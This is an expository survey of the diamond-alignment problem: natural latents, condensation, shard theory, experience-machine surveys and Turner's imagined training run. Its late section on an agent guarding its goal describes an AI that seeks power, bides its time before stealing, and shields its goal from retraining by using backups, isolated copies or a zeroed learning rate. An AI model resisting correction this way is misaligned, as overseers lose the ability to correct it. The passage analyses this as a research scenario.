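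Alice and Bob can partly repair this by each building a latent by redrawing every part of the observations at random from its probabilities given the other parts. In the example, the latents still differ by about a million bits, but Alice and Bob disagree by only about 100 bits on what a given value of the latent implies about X. A July 2024 addition extended this to other cases, with a bound that worsens as the number of parts grows. In the discussion of the 2025 paper, Wentworth conceded that the main theorem still isn't robust when predictions agree only approximately, though a version based on Solomonoff's weighting of programs is. The concession matters because a reader had hoped for the much stronger conclusion that an AI only slightly better than people at predicting some part of the world would need concepts of it close to theirs.

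*Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* (2026) connects the two conditions to work from the 1970s on what correlated variables have in common. An exact natural latent is an idealisation, because almost any noise in the observations destroys it. If Alice and Bob each see the same random bit, that bit is an exact natural latent. But if Bob's copy is replaced with a new random bit 1% of the time, they still share 0.955 bits of information, yet the only variables they can both calculate with certainty are constants.

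A follow-up, *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026), derives a rule that links the errors for any latent A:

I(A; X₁ | X₂) + I(A; X₂ | X₁) = I(A; X₁, X₂) − I(X₁; X₂) + I(X₁; X₂ | A)

I stands for shared information, and the left-hand side measures how much of the concept cannot be learned from one part alone. It increases if A contains more than the two parts have in common or leaves some of what they have in common unexplained. For two normally distributed measurements with a correlation of 0.8, a latent that explains everything they have in common must contain at least 0.42 bits that cannot be learned from each measurement alone. Allowing 0.05 bits of unexplained agreement lowers this minimum to 0.26 bits. As the correlation approaches 1, the minimum for a full explanation rises to 0.5 bits.

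The half bit also appears in long runs of rolls of a biased die, and so in isotope ratios. Someone who has counted the isotopes at one end of the stone can double the sample by counting at the other end. This halves the variance of the estimate, which adds half a bit of information however large the first sample was. Half a bit is a small loss for a quantity already known to many decimal places. The lattice type largely avoids this loss because it has only two possible values, and a million atoms are enough to tell them apart.

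### The withdrawn proof

The 2025 paper requires each part to determine the latent. An older, looser definition lets the latent contain some randomness, and requires only that someone who has seen one part would learn nothing more about the latent from the other. The strict theorem would cover many more cases if a loose natural latent always came with a strict one that was nearly as good. Wentworth and Lorell had offered a $500 prize for settling whether this was true, and in August 2025 they published their own answer, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*.

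It relied on a lemma from Wentworth and Lorell's *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, which claimed that redrawing a latent from one part of the observations makes its redundancy error at most nine times larger. The proof shrank all the errors towards zero, replaced the Kullback–Leibler divergence there with a simpler distance, and applied the result to errors of every size. Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen, who had been planning to try for the prize, recount in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* that they worked through the proof for about 20 hours before they found a fatal flaw. The simpler distance is accurate only when the ratio of the two probabilities being compared is close to 1. Shrinking 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.002 and 0.001 reduces the difference between them, but one is still twice the other. Harwood and Gillen found a case in which the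 error grew more than tenfold, and later one with no limit on its growth.

A replacement lemma using a different measure of error, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, followed in October 2025, and a new proof of the full statement appeared in August 2026. The episode affected the claim that the strict definition loses no generality, but not the theorem about Alice and Bob, which uses the strict definition throughout.

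While the question was open, *Alfred Harwood's Shortform* also noted that some latent always meets the strict conditions to some degree. A constant latent satisfies the redundancy condition perfectly, and its mediation error equals the information that the two parts share. A small error therefore means little by itself. If the ends of a crystal share 20 bits, a latent with an error of 19 bits is barely better than one that contains no information about the crystal.

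### The shortage of examples

*A Test Suite for Concepts*, published in June 2026, criticizes work on natural latents for relying on hand-waving to connect the mathematics to examples. It proposes testing every new piece of theory against a fixed list of concepts, much as programmers run a set of tests after changing their code. The draft list pairs general categories with individual things, such as dogs with a fictitious dog called Fido, and leaves out verbs and adjectives.

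The crystal example supports the complaint. The conditions were easy to check once X₁ and X₂ were two samples from one stone, but the general category needed large sets of stones, and the owner's name needed sales records. The theorem doesn't specify which parts Alice should use, so an example can look more convincing than it is if someone chose the parts to suit the concept.

Readers proposed harder cases. One worried that "chair" isn't natural, because rocking chairs, stools and airplane seats have little in common except that a person can sit on them. "Gemstone" may be similar, since it covers whatever people cut and wear. Another reader suggested honesty, noting that a person who puts out poisoned bait deceives the ants that carry it home, but few would call that dishonest, perhaps because people don't see themselves as communicating with ants. That reader wondered whether a superintelligent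 AI would view people the same way. According to an anecdote in the comments, Yudkowsky offered "unicorn", "paradox" and "the least non-interesting number".

A sequel by the same author, *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* (2026), stresses that every latent belongs to a particular environment. Aliens who landed on Earth might lack human concepts until they had observed it with similar senses. Language models have mostly observed text written by people, so they would find natural latents over passages about diamonds, not pieces of diamond. Wentworth goes further, commenting that anyone who tries to apply the theory directly to language models is probably very confused. The sequel still argues that natural latents should work for all kinds of minds that observe similar surroundings, but acknowledges that they are hard to find.

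### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's *Condensation: a theory of concepts* (2025) has a similar aim but assigns a separate latent to each group of observed variables. Suppose two samples come from one diamond and two from another. All four samples share a lattice type, the two from each stone share an orientation, and each sample has its own vibrations. No single variable is a natural latent over all four, because the lattice type doesn't explain why both samples from one stone point the same way, and neither stone's orientation can be inferred from the other stone's samples. Condensation can represent the lattice type, the orientations and the vibrations as separate latents.

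To compare models, Eisenstat considers every group of samples. For each group, he adds up the information in all the latents that contribute to it and compares the total with the minimum needed to describe the group. A model that stored the orientations of two stones in one variable would score badly, because describing the first stone would require retrieving the second stone's orientation too. Demski's review, *Condensation*, presents Eisenstat's approach and natural latents as two attempts at a clear account of how a reasoner should posit latent variables.

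Eisenstat's main result is that models with perfect scores have matching concepts. More exactly, if any latent is grouped with all the broader ones that cover the same samples, each model's group is a function of the other's. Bob can therefore work out Alice's orientation for the first stone from his own latents for that stone and for all four samples, though perhaps not from either latent alone. An approximate version, which *Research Directions in Condensation* (2026) calls the objectivity theorem, allows for information that has leaked into neighbouring concepts.

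This is a more realistic picture of a mind with many concepts, but a perfect score again requires each sample to reveal every latent that contributes to it. Condensation also requires the agents to agree on some of the data, and Demski's *Condensation and Relevance* gives the readings of scientific instruments as an example. Under either theory, an agent that has just discovered nuclei must therefore work out which of its old predictions still hold.

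### From a shared variable to a goal

Even if the conditions hold and "diamond" is a function of the AI's latents, the theorem establishes only that this function exists, and designers need to know what it is. This limitation is most serious for AIXI-tl, because a program's entire memory can count as Bob's latent. The memory determines everything the program will predict, so it mediates trivially. The theorem then guarantees only the undisputed fact that the lattice type depends on the memory in some way.

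The proof suggests a method. The designers could use the AI's model to generate the predicted X₁ from a value of the AI's latent, then apply f₁, their own test for lattice type. If X₁ is a description of atoms at one end of a stone, they must first find those atoms in the AI's model, which requires the same unknown map they are looking for. If X₁ is a webcam feed, they can read it, but the AI's goal is then about images rather than diamond.

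The errors are also averages over the stones that Alice and Bob expect to meet. In the crystal example, one damaged sample in 1,000 looked like the wrong type of lattice. A maximizer chooses which stones to make, and if damaged material that looks like diamond is easier to make than diamond, the maximizer will make nothing else. For the guarantee to hold, Alice and Bob would have to agree about the results of the maximizer's plans as well as about what they observe when nobody interferes. A commenter on the channel example made a related proposal that the distance between two models should depend on what they predict about the effects of actions.

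*Why Care About Natural Latents?* presents the conditions as a way to relate the internals of a neural network to those of a human's model. Wentworth's longer-term plan is to look through an AI's concepts for a suitable one and make it the target of the AI's search. One critic doubts that a trained AI will have a single place where someone could insert a target. The critic compares this to editing a person to care only about proving one mathematical theorem, and argues that the person's existing habits, principles and loyalties would soon return.

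## What people's attachment to real objects shows

People also have no obvious place where a goal could be specified, yet some of them care about diamonds and want the stones themselves, not pictures of them. In July 2022 Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, who were developing a theory of how people come to have values, argued that alignment researchers had neglected this fact. Turner wrote up the argument and credited Pope with the habit that led to it, asking how people handle whatever part of the alignment problem one is stuck on.

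### The argument from existing minds

Some people value real diamonds, dogs and one another. Some chain of causes led them to do so, even if nobody can describe it yet, so a researcher who studies how people come to value things is looking for an explanation that certainly exists. By contrast, there may be no compact way to make AIXI value diamonds. Turner also thought an explanation of the human case would be more useful, because he expected the first AI systems with general intelligence to acquire their values much as a person does within a lifetime, and hardly at all in the way someone might give values to AIXI-tl.

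Turner illustrated this with an alien visitor who says that its people solved alignment long ago, without ever learning to find concepts inside a learned world model. They built "protein computers", meaning people, and trained them with fairly crude rewards tied to the senses. Some of the computers ended up with human values. The alien has forgotten the details and can't promise that the method works for greater intelligence, but it leaves a few billion of the computers behind. Turner thought that many alignment researchers should then drop everything to find out how the computers worked. He conceded in a note that the aliens had aimed at these values on purpose, which evolution did not.

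The explanation must exist, but it could be too long or complicated for anyone to use. Turner accepted that human values might be too hard to understand for now, though he thought the evidence that they are a hopeless mess was surprisingly weak. He wanted researchers to revisit the question after each major discovery about machine learning.

Turner's sharper criticism was of the diamond puzzle itself. He thought that going from "build a mind that cares about diamonds" to utility functions that scan Turing machines was like hearing that a friend has lost their phone and asking whether they have checked a particular latitude and longitude, given to five decimal places. Nothing the friend said points to that place. Turner had made similar leaps himself. In 2018 he thought of an AI that would simulate many ways its designers might have misspecified it and avoid plans that usually turned out badly.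 He hadn't first asked how people come to want to be helpful or open to correction.

Yudkowsky's *ontology identification* does turn to AIXI quickly. It states the goal of making diamonds, says it will introduce the general issues by trying specific methods, and then takes up AIXI as "the classic unbounded agent". That is a reason to use AIXI as a teaching example, but a weak reason to think a solution lies in that direction. After a long discussion with a researcher who works on ontology identification, Turner added a note narrowing his criticism. He wrote that there might be valid reasons to study the problem for AIXI-tl, and that his complaint was that the text jumped to it without giving evidence. He had separate reasons for finding ontology identification unattractive, but wasn't arguing for them there.

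The researcher thought that nobody expects a real AI to look like AIXI-tl. Computer scientists who study how hard problems are assume a machine with unlimited memory and ignore constant factors, and what they learn still applies to real computers. On this view, people fit the framework as the easy case, in which searching a learned model for the diamond concept happens to work without any special method. The research aims to find a method that also works in hard cases. Turner asked how anyone knew that substituting AIXI-tl for a real AI was harmless, or that the problem had a compact solution in AIXI's terms. He also doubted that people came to like diamonds through anything like a search of their brains for the right concept.

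Turner seems right that AIXI-tl has many features no real learner shares. But the trouble came from its hypotheses, which nobody can read and which only have to predict well. The same is true of a neural network and, to a large extent, of a child's brain. Something has to tie a child's motives to a world model that didn't exist when the child's genes were fixed.

### Genes and learned concepts

A week before the argument about diamonds, Turner had argued in print that genes face the same obstacle with the brain as designers do with an AI, since designers can't write code in advance that finds a concept such as "tree" in the AI's learned world model. The cortex probably starts out more or less random and learns its concepts from experience, so a concept such as death won't form at a location that a gene could have specified in advance.

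If so, genes can't build a circuit that makes people afraid when they think about death, or one that detects thoughts about family, or one that detects that a person is being cheated. Turner's list also includes a case close to utility rebinding. When someone first learns that animals are made of cells, no inherited circuit can recognise that the person's ontology is changing and carry their values over to the new one. People who still love their dogs after a biology lesson must do so by some more general means.

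Genes can specify circuits that respond to sensory input, because the nerves from the eye arrive at predictable places in the brain. An inherited circuit could respond to cute faces by releasing a reward signal. Anything more abstract would have to develop from simple circuits like this and the brain's general learning process.

Turner described three possibilities. Genes might overcome the obstacle in a way designers could copy, they might overcome it in a way designers can't copy, or they might not overcome it, in which case learning produces most human values without the genes having access to the concepts involved. He favoured the third, and thought that either it or the first would be enormous news for alignment. His claim makes the human case more informative, because if genes had privileged access to people's concepts, the way people come to value real things would be little help to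 designers who lack that access.

People who are blind from birth care about other people as much as anyone does, even though the functional areas of their brains are organised very differently. Turner used this to answer a possible objection, that concepts might form in roughly the same place in everybody, as the early stages of vision do. An inherited circuit that located the concept "person" by its usual position would target the wrong place in the brains of people born blind.

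The ontology researcher had a better objection, that an inherited circuit could find a concept from examples without the genes specifying where in the brain it would be. As a deliberately crude illustration, genes might encode the equivalent of ten pictures of trees and, once the brain has matured, connect a motive to whichever neuron responds most strongly to them. Death could be identified similarly, as the thing that follows severe illness, resembles dreamless sleep and leaves other creatures unable to act. A rough description would be enough to pick out the right concept. The researcher thought that people work this way and that the method probably works in many present neural networks, but worried about whether examples would still pick out the right thing in a far more capable mind with far stranger concepts.

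Turner's side replied that children often have to be told that death is bad and isn't a long sleep, which shouldn't be necessary if the aversion were built in. Anyone with other goals can also work out that dying would frustrate those goals. A third participant suggested that genes might cause the brain to store the face a baby sees most often and tie it to reward, which would usually pick out a parent. Turner agreed that genes could do that, but thought it wasn't the same as finding the concept "family" in a learned world model.

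Heredity is another source of doubt. *The heritability of human values* uses behaviour genetics to criticise Turner and Pope's wider theory, and a commenter elsewhere cited twin studies as evidence that genes account for part of the variation in people's biases. Turner replied that mathematical ability also seems to be heritable, although natural selection can hardly have built in a talent for mathematics. Genes might affect it by setting how parts of the brain learn. This answers the crude version of the objection, since a trait can be heritable without any gene referring to a concept.

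His own confidence has changed a lot. He first gave a less than 4% chance that people inherit a circuit that checks whether they are thinking about other people. A conversation raised his estimate that genes have access to several interesting mental events to 8%. He lowered it to 3% in August 2022, after reading a 1950s critique of the idea that chicks peck by instinct, which traced the movements back to the embryo. In October 2024 he raised it to 30% because of gradient routing, a training method that steers what a neural network learns about a topic into a chosen region. If designers can do that, perhaps genes can make concepts form in roughly predictable places. At 30%, the premise that genes lack this access is still more likely true than not, but it supports the argument less strongly than it did in 2022.

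### Taste, smell and the two buttons

If genes reach only the senses, we would expect motives to be tied to sensations, and for food they seem to be. Animals have to obtain fat and sugar, a problem much like obtaining diamond, and they solve it with tongues and noses that respond to chemicals. One writer on alignment complained that Arbital's long treatment of diamonds overlooks this. The tongue can be fooled, but it takes far more effort than fooling the eye. Films and games have replaced a great deal of real visual experience, while synthetic substitutes have replaced much less of the real fat and sugar in food.

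The writer imagined an agent with a sensor that it would have to apply to a diamond, as an animal licks salt. A picture on a screen would not satisfy it. But the agent could collect the reward from the same diamond forever and have no reason to make another, whereas an animal can collect the reward from a chocolate bar only once, because eating uses it up. The writer thought that getting an agent to accumulate diamonds would take much more design work.

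On this account, human values start out attached to chemical signals, which is awkward for the claim that they attach to external objects. The writer answered that values don't stay attached to those signals. Adults have learned habits and plans that guard against empty rewards, and most people avoid heroin although they know it would feel wonderful. The writer expected the same people to refuse a machine that offered perfect fake experiences, because of what they had learned rather than an inborn preference for the real thing.

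A thought experiment about a dog tests the difference. One button makes the dog sad but leaves its owner believing it is happy, while another makes the dog happy but leaves the owner believing it is sad. Most owners would presumably press the second. A commenter on Turner's argument doubted that this shows the owner values the dog itself, because the owner chooses using a present estimate of how the dog will be, and that estimate is also in the owner's head. This is true, but it fits Wentworth's account, in which people's values are functions of variables in their own models. The owner maximizes the present estimate of the dog's happiness rather than a future belief about it. That distinction matters to a designer because an agent that treated diamonds the same way would leave its webcam uncovered.

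### Choosing between reality and a simulation

Philosophers have asked the same question about a whole life. *The Experience Machine* (Nozick, 1974) describes an imaginary device that could give people any experience they wanted. They would float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains, convinced that they were making a friend or writing a great novel. Nozick expected readers to refuse to use it, and many philosophers took the refusal as proof that people value more than how their lives feel.

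Later researchers put versions of the choice to survey participants, with very different results.

| Choice | Participants | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|
| Enter Nozick's machine or stay out (Weijers) | 79 | 84% |
| A shortened version of the same choice (Hindriks and Douven) | – | 71% |
| Leave a machine for an unknown real life (De Brigard) | – | 54% |
| Leave it for life in a maximum-security prison (De Brigard) | – | 13% |
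| Leave it for life as a rich artist in Monaco (De Brigard) | – | 50% |
| For a stranger: reality, or a far more enjoyable machine (Weijers) | 82 | about 45% |
| For a stranger: reality, or an equally happy machine (Rowland) | 81 | 90% |

The first two results overstate how much people value reality. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, Dan Weijers found that 34% of those who refused Nozick's machine had rejected part of the story, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down. Others said they had responsibilities to their families, which the question told them to ignore. Training in philosophy doesn't seem to prevent such failures of imagination. In a 2018 study by Guido Löhr, 46% of the philosophers who chose reality showed them, as did 39% of the other people who chose it.

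Felipe De Brigard reversed the choice to test whether people were just reluctant to change their lives. He asked participants to imagine learning that their whole life so far had been a simulation. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that 54% wanted to return to reality when they were told nothing about it, and only half did when they were told they would have a luxurious life in Monaco. In *Reality Doesn’t Matter*, De Brigard (2025) still argues that attachment to the status quo and aversion to risk may explain the original refusals. The encyclopedia's case for this explanation relies on the 13% figure, but that comes from the prison version, where the alternative to the machine was miserable. The fall from 84% to about half is a fairer comparison, though inertia may not fully explain it, since leaving the machine would also mean losing everyone the participant had ever known.

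Weijers tried to remove the status quo altogether by asking about a stranger who had already spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and who wouldn't remember the choice. Nearly all the stranger's best experiences had come from the machine. About 55% of respondents thought he should choose the machine. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (2017), Richard Rowland pointed out that this doesn't test whether reality matters, because the two lives also differ in happiness. Someone may value reality and still think that a much happier life is worth more. Rowland repeated the survey with both lives equally happy, and 73 of 81 people chose reality. Seven of the other eight gave explanations showing that they had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine safer or more pleasant.

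The encyclopedia calls the study badly flawed because participants couldn't answer that the lives were equally good. This is a real flaw, but it can hardly explain the result. If all 81 participants had been indifferent and ticked a box at random, the chance of 73 or more choosing reality would be less than one in a trillion. Participants also had to explain their choice, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. A more serious problem is that participants gave up nothing by choosing reality in this version. Even someone who thinks that only happiness matters, but isn't quite sure, should choose the real life in case being real is worth something.

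The two surveys about a stranger can be put together. Let w be the extra value a person places on living in reality, and let g be how much more the machine offers in happiness. The person chooses reality when

w > g

In Rowland's version g is zero, so the result suggests that w is above zero for nine people in ten. In Weijers's version g is large, and w exceeds it for somewhat under half. The comparison is rough, because Weijers asked students and Rowland recruited people online, but it suggests that most people value contact with reality and many will give it up for a large enough gain. A diamond maximizer mustn't do so for any gain, because no number of convincing pictures should make up for a missing gram of diamond.

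Another variant replaces the machine with a pill that makes people feel wonderful but doesn't change how they perceive the world. Hindriks and Douven found that the share choosing pleasure rose from 29% to 53%. Some of the increase may be because pills are more familiar than tanks with electrodes. An increase would also be expected if people objected to the machine partly because it cuts them off from the world.

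Participants in all these surveys are told which life is real and which is simulated, and only have to say which they prefer. The designers of a diamond maximizer would have to find the difference between real and simulated objects themselves, in an unfamiliar world model.

### Originals, copies and disguises

A life in a machine differs from a real one in so many ways that it is hard to tell which differences matter to people. Studies of single objects come closer to separating an object's history from what it is made of.

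In 2008 the psychologists Bruce Hood and Paul Bloom reported experiments in which a conjuring trick convinced young children that a machine could duplicate any object exactly. They offered to copy a toy each child had brought and asked which of the two the child wanted. Children who had brought a long-time attachment object that they slept with were less willing to take the copy than children who had brought an ordinary favourite toy. Some wouldn't let the machine copy it at all. In a second experiment, children often valued an object more than its copy if they thought the original had belonged to Queen Elizabeth II. They showed no such preference when the object was special because it was made of silver.

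The children who clung to an old toy valued that particular toy, so no description of its material or appearance would have captured what they wanted. A goal like this depends on tracking one object through time. The silver object is a better parallel for the diamond maximizer, because the maximizer would accept any copy of a diamond that was also made of diamond.

Adults also care about an object's history. Scientific American's *People Want AI To Help Artists, Not Be The Artist* describes a survey in which people named a favourite work of art and then imagined discovering that AI had made all of it. More than 62% said they would like it less, even though it would look or sound the same. Another 32% said it would make no difference, and nearly 5% said they would like it more. Respondents were predicting their reactions and may have been wrong.

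People can also care about how they see an object. *Seeing a Work of Art Indirectly* asked people to imagine travelling to a museum to see a painting as important as the Mona Lisa and finding that they couldn't view it directly. Its subtitle reports that a mirror is better than a live monitor. Both show the original as it is at that moment, so the preference is partly about the causal path between the painting and the viewer. A designer who used human reactions to teach an AI about paintings would have to decide whether to keep that preference.

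Children's judgements about what a thing is give different evidence. In experiments published in 1989, the psychologist Frank Keil told children about a raccoon that doctors had made to look exactly like a skunk, dyeing its fur black with a white stripe and giving it a sac of foul-smelling liquid. The youngest children, in kindergarten, usually said it was now a skunk, but by about the age of ten, most said it was still a raccoon. Children of all ages tended to agree that a coffee pot rebuilt as a bird feeder had become a bird feeder.

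The older children knew almost nothing about what makes an animal a raccoon. They seem to have used the word for whatever lies beneath the appearance, and left open what that might turn out to be. This is close to what Yudkowsky wanted from an agent that learns about nuclei. The change with age also fits Turner's view that people learn such habits, though an inborn tendency that matures slowly would produce the same pattern. But the children were only sorting animals, and someone can be certain that an animal is still a raccoon without caring whether it is one.

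### Laboratory-grown diamonds

Some readers disputed that anyone values diamonds in the required sense. One said he knew of no one who wanted diamonds, as defined by their chemistry, for their own sake, and that much of the demand came from deceptive marketing and monopoly. If so, people who buy diamonds want a scarce symbol of wealth. Turner replied that, on introspection, he felt weakly attracted to the idea of acquiring some. He had claimed only that some people want diamonds and that this has an explanation, not that people are born wanting them. Another reader added that the argument would work equally well with dogs or nature.

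Laboratories can now grow crystals with the same composition and structure as mined diamonds. In July 2018 the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices misleading advertising, dropped the word "natural" from the definition of diamond in its guides for jewellers. The remaining definition covers only composition and structure, requiring essentially pure carbon in a cubic crystal. A grown stone meets it, and would also meet Yudkowsky's definition, which counts carbon neighbours. Sellers still have to tell customers that a stone came from a laboratory, so the commission treated origin as something buyers care about even though it is no longer part of the definition.

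The prices of mined and laboratory-grown diamonds have since moved far apart. De Beers, the best-known seller of mined diamonds, began selling laboratory-grown jewellery in 2018 at $800 a carat. In 2025, after wholesale prices collapsed, it announced that it would close the business. By then, a laboratory-grown stone cost a small fraction of the price of a mined stone of similar size and quality.

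If every buyer cared only about the crystal, nobody would pay more for a mined diamond than a grown one, and the price gap would close. So at least some buyers want more than carbon atoms with four carbon neighbours, which supports the objection about marketing. The size of the gap is weak evidence that many buyers do. Grown stones fell in price largely because they became cheap to make, and a modest number of people who insist on mined stones can keep the price of those up. The gap also doesn't show that these people value a stone's history for itself, since they may expect to resell it or care what a fiancée will think.

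Buyers of lab-grown diamonds are evidence on the other side. If people wanted only the look of a diamond, moissanite could serve most of them at least as well. Yet some customers choose a lab-grown diamond, knowing that it isn't rare. They might be paying for the crystal or for the right to call it a diamond, and we can't tell which from sales figures alone.

An AI that learned about diamonds from this market would therefore find at least two concepts that people call "diamond", one that depends only on the crystal and one that also depends on where the crystal came from. A universe full of newly made diamond would contain almost nothing that satisfied the second concept.

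### From people to more capable agents

Someone who loves diamonds buys a ring and perhaps some earrings, without searching every arrangement of matter they could bring about for the one that scores highest on their idea of a diamond. Most of the failures described so far arise in that kind of search, whether it turns up moissanite, a photograph over the lens or a glassy carbon that passes the simulator's test. A jewellery buyer whose concept has the same weaknesses may never run into them, so a concept that is good enough for a person could still fail as the target of a maximizer. The ontology researcher similarly said that people use the crudest solution that works often enough, while alignment researchers want an airtight one. Turner asked how the researcher knew the human solution was crude, and suspected that the demand for an airtight one might reflect confusion about how alignment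 works in practice.

Human values might not survive a large increase in ability either. A commenter argued that people's values look stable only because people are so limited, and that if they could rewrite their own minds, they would lose much of what they now care about. A defender of Turner's view noted that learning about evolution, neuroscience or quantum physics doesn't make people's morality collapse. The ontology researcher agreed for most cases but mentioned people who go through a crisis when physics seems to threaten free will. These examples show how values hold up when beliefs change and intelligence stays about the same, not when a mind becomes much more capable than a person.

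Power may matter as much as intelligence. People are fairly considerate of one another, but they have always lived among others of roughly equal strength, and they treat animals much worse. An animal lover in the discussion offered vegans as a counterexample, since they care about creatures with far less power than themselves. Designers need to build only one system, so it wouldn't matter that most people aren't like this if someone could find out what makes the exceptions different. That is a reasonable reply to the claim that no mind cares about much weaker creatures. But a vegan can't overpower the rest of humanity, and nobody has observed whether a person's concern for animals would survive gaining that power.

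Turner wanted to know the mechanism behind people's attachment to real objects, not to argue from how well people behave to how well a more powerful AI would. He compared this to flight. No bird can lift a ton, but the aerodynamics that keeps birds up also works for aircraft that carry far more. Wilbur Wright watched birds roll by changing the angle of their wingtips, and he and his brother controlled their first aircraft by twisting its wings. The comparison supports studying people, but it also shows how much is missing, because the Wrights could see what the wingtips were doing. One commenter likened Turner's argument to announcing that nuclear forces hold a wealth of untapped energy, which is true but not useful until someone finds a way to tap it. Turner later tried to fill part of the gap by proposing a way to train an AI to care about diamonds.

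## Training an agent to pursue diamonds

Turner's proposal, *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (October 2022), describes an imaginary training run in which ordinary machine-learning methods produce an AI that makes a great deal of diamond. Turner invented the details and expected many of them to be wrong. He thought language models were a more likely route to advanced AI, but he wrote about an agent that learns from rewards because he found it easier to reason about. The AI kills everyone in the story, which Turner allowed because he was testing only whether designers could aim an AI at diamonds.

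### Teaching a robot to approach diamonds

A large neural network first learns to predict images, text and other data. The data contain more about diamonds than usual, and Turner expected the network to form a concept of diamond because the concept helps it predict. Next, the network learns to control a robot by imitating recordings of people in simulations. Some of these people want diamonds and walk towards them, so representing diamonds also helps the network imitate the recordings.

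The designers then switch to reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely if they tend to lead to reward. They reward the robot for going near a diamond, which it already does some of the time because it has copied people. Turner expected the rewards to build on the robot's existing concept of a diamond and teach it a simple rule: if a diamond is nearby, move towards it. He calls a learned influence like this, which affects the agent's decisions in some situations but not others, a shard.

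The same rewards could also teach the robot to approach any gem, or anything shiny. To prevent this, the designers replace the diamond with decoys and penalize the robot for approaching them.

| Scene | Reward for approaching | Rule that the scene weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond | Positive | – |
| Sapphire | Negative | Go to gems |
| Five chairs | Negative | Go to objects |
| White shiny object, not a diamond | Negative | Go to shiny things |
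| Small object, not a diamond | Negative | Go to small things |
| Nothing | None | – |

Designers who can see which features a diamond activates inside the network could build scenes in which only the diamond feature predicts the reward. Turner also mentions putting a "diamond" label under the stone to activate the concept more strongly. The designers would then need labelled decoys too, or the robot might learn to look for labels.

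Turner wanted all this to happen early, while the agent knows nothing about its own training. An agent that liked shiny things and understood its training might avoid the decoys to stop its designers from changing it. Early training may also help with the problem of mistaken labels, since an agent with no model of the people who give rewards can't yet learn to pursue whatever fools them. Turner thought a few mistaken rewards would do little harm.

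The tasks then get harder, from walking up to a diamond to winning simulated chess games and solving real mazes, always with a diamond at the end. The agent may come to value mazes too, but the diamond is the only thing present at every reward. The network also keeps learning to predict, so its world model gains new concepts, some of which may be alien to people. Turner expected the diamond concept to keep guiding the agent's decisions because those decisions already earn the reward, leaving little for a newer concept to improve.

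The designers also offer the agent gambles. It gets a negative reward for choosing two diamonds for certain and a positive reward for choosing a 50% chance of five, which yields 2.5 diamonds on average. This teaches it to pursue a higher expected number of diamonds and not to stop at a few.

### Many diamonds and no exact definition

The designers in this story never write down what a diamond is. Turner thought they wouldn't have to settle how pure a stone must be or which arrangements of atoms count, because the agent's behaviour depends on a concept that things can fit more or less well. The better something fits, the more strongly the agent moves towards it, so it seeks out typical diamonds. If the same shard still governs the agent when it is much more capable, the agent will steer towards futures that contain typical diamonds. As evidence that this is possible, Turner noted that some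 people come to care about diamonds without a definition.

This is a reasonable answer to the puzzles about isotopes and crystal defects, since an agent could decide them either way and still make plenty of ordinary diamond. The harder case is an object that fits the agent's concept better than any real diamond does. Turner expected the agent, like the dog owner choosing between two buttons, to judge plans by its present concept and reject any that would only fool its future self. But the agent might still overrate a plan by mistake and choose it. Turner accepted that this would happen, but only a little.

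Turner was also asking for less than Yudkowsky had. He wanted an AI that makes lots of diamonds, and in December 2022 he added a note stressing that the story doesn't try to produce a maximizer. He thought it would be extremely hard, and "anti-natural", to get an agent that settles on optimizing a single familiar quantity. The comparable success with human values would be an AI that really helps people and has other goals too. Such an agent may search less relentlessly for objects that exploit flaws in its concept of a diamond. Yet Turner's agent ends up with control of the world and a stable utility function in which the desire for more diamonds dominates, so much of the pressure to find such objects could return.

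### An agent that guards its own goal

As the agent becomes more capable, it learns to seek power because power is useful in many tasks. It also acquires weaker desires for reward and human approval. By the time it can steal diamonds, it understands that stealing them would be unwise, so it waits.

The agent also learns about itself, because its choices affect what it will see next. Turner compares it to someone who wants pretzels only when a bag is nearby. If they don't know this about themselves, they will wrongly predict that they can walk past the bag without eating any. The agent learns which of its shards are active in which situations, and eventually how further training would change them.

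From then on, the agent protects its goal. It rejects plans that would weaken its interest in diamonds because it predicts that they would lead to fewer diamonds. It can test changes on an isolated copy of itself, return to a backup, or briefly set its learning rate to zero so that an update has no effect. Turner thought the agent would find it easier than people would to keep its successors' goals intact, because it can inspect its own workings and its successors are modified versions of itself.

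Finally, the agent resolves the conflicts between its shards. An agent that stops to look at a nearby diamond might miss a brief chance to acquire 100 others far away. If it acquired the 100 first, it could look at the nearby one afterwards, so a consistent policy would better satisfy both its desire to look at diamonds and its desire to acquire them. Turner expected the agent to rewrite itself to follow such a policy, with the desire to acquire diamonds having the most influence.

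Turner listed five open questions. The first is whether shard theory is broadly right. The second and third are how to make sure that the diamond concept forms and that the diamond shard forms around it. He considered these two relatively easy to check, because both happen early in training and researchers can study them in weaker systems. The fourth is how to connect the diamond shard to the agent's model of itself, so that other shards don't remove it. He thought this would probably need a better theory of how values form.

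The fifth question is about ontology. Suppose the agent thinks it is a robot and then discovers that it is a program running across a server farm. Some of its desires are about being near diamonds, and it is unclear what "near" means for a program spread over many buildings. Turner asked whether such desires would still be active after the discovery, and left the question for further thought. The unreflective version of the diamond puzzle avoids this difficulty by placing the agent outside the world, but an agent trained in the real world would face it.

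### Soares's objections

Soares published a short reply a few days later. He praised the proposal for being concrete but doubted that any part of it would work.

His first objection was that the training would never produce general intelligence, because a robot trained only to reach diamonds has no need to think. If the designers added tasks that required thinking, he argued, the rewards would also reinforce goals such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. Turner answered that his tasks already required thought, since designers can take any task with a lot of room for improvement and put a diamond at the end. He didn't mind if the agent also came to value understanding the world. On whether the agent could exceed human ability, he noted that simple statistical formulas often beat experts, who know which facts matter but weigh them badly. Reinforcement learning might similarly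 find better ways to combine skills that the network had copied from people.

This objection looks weaker now than it did in 2022. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) describes the usual training of the most advanced AI systems as prediction, then fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning, which is much the same order as in Turner's story. But their training didn't center on a single object such as a diamond, so their success doesn't show what an agent trained to pursue diamonds would end up wanting.

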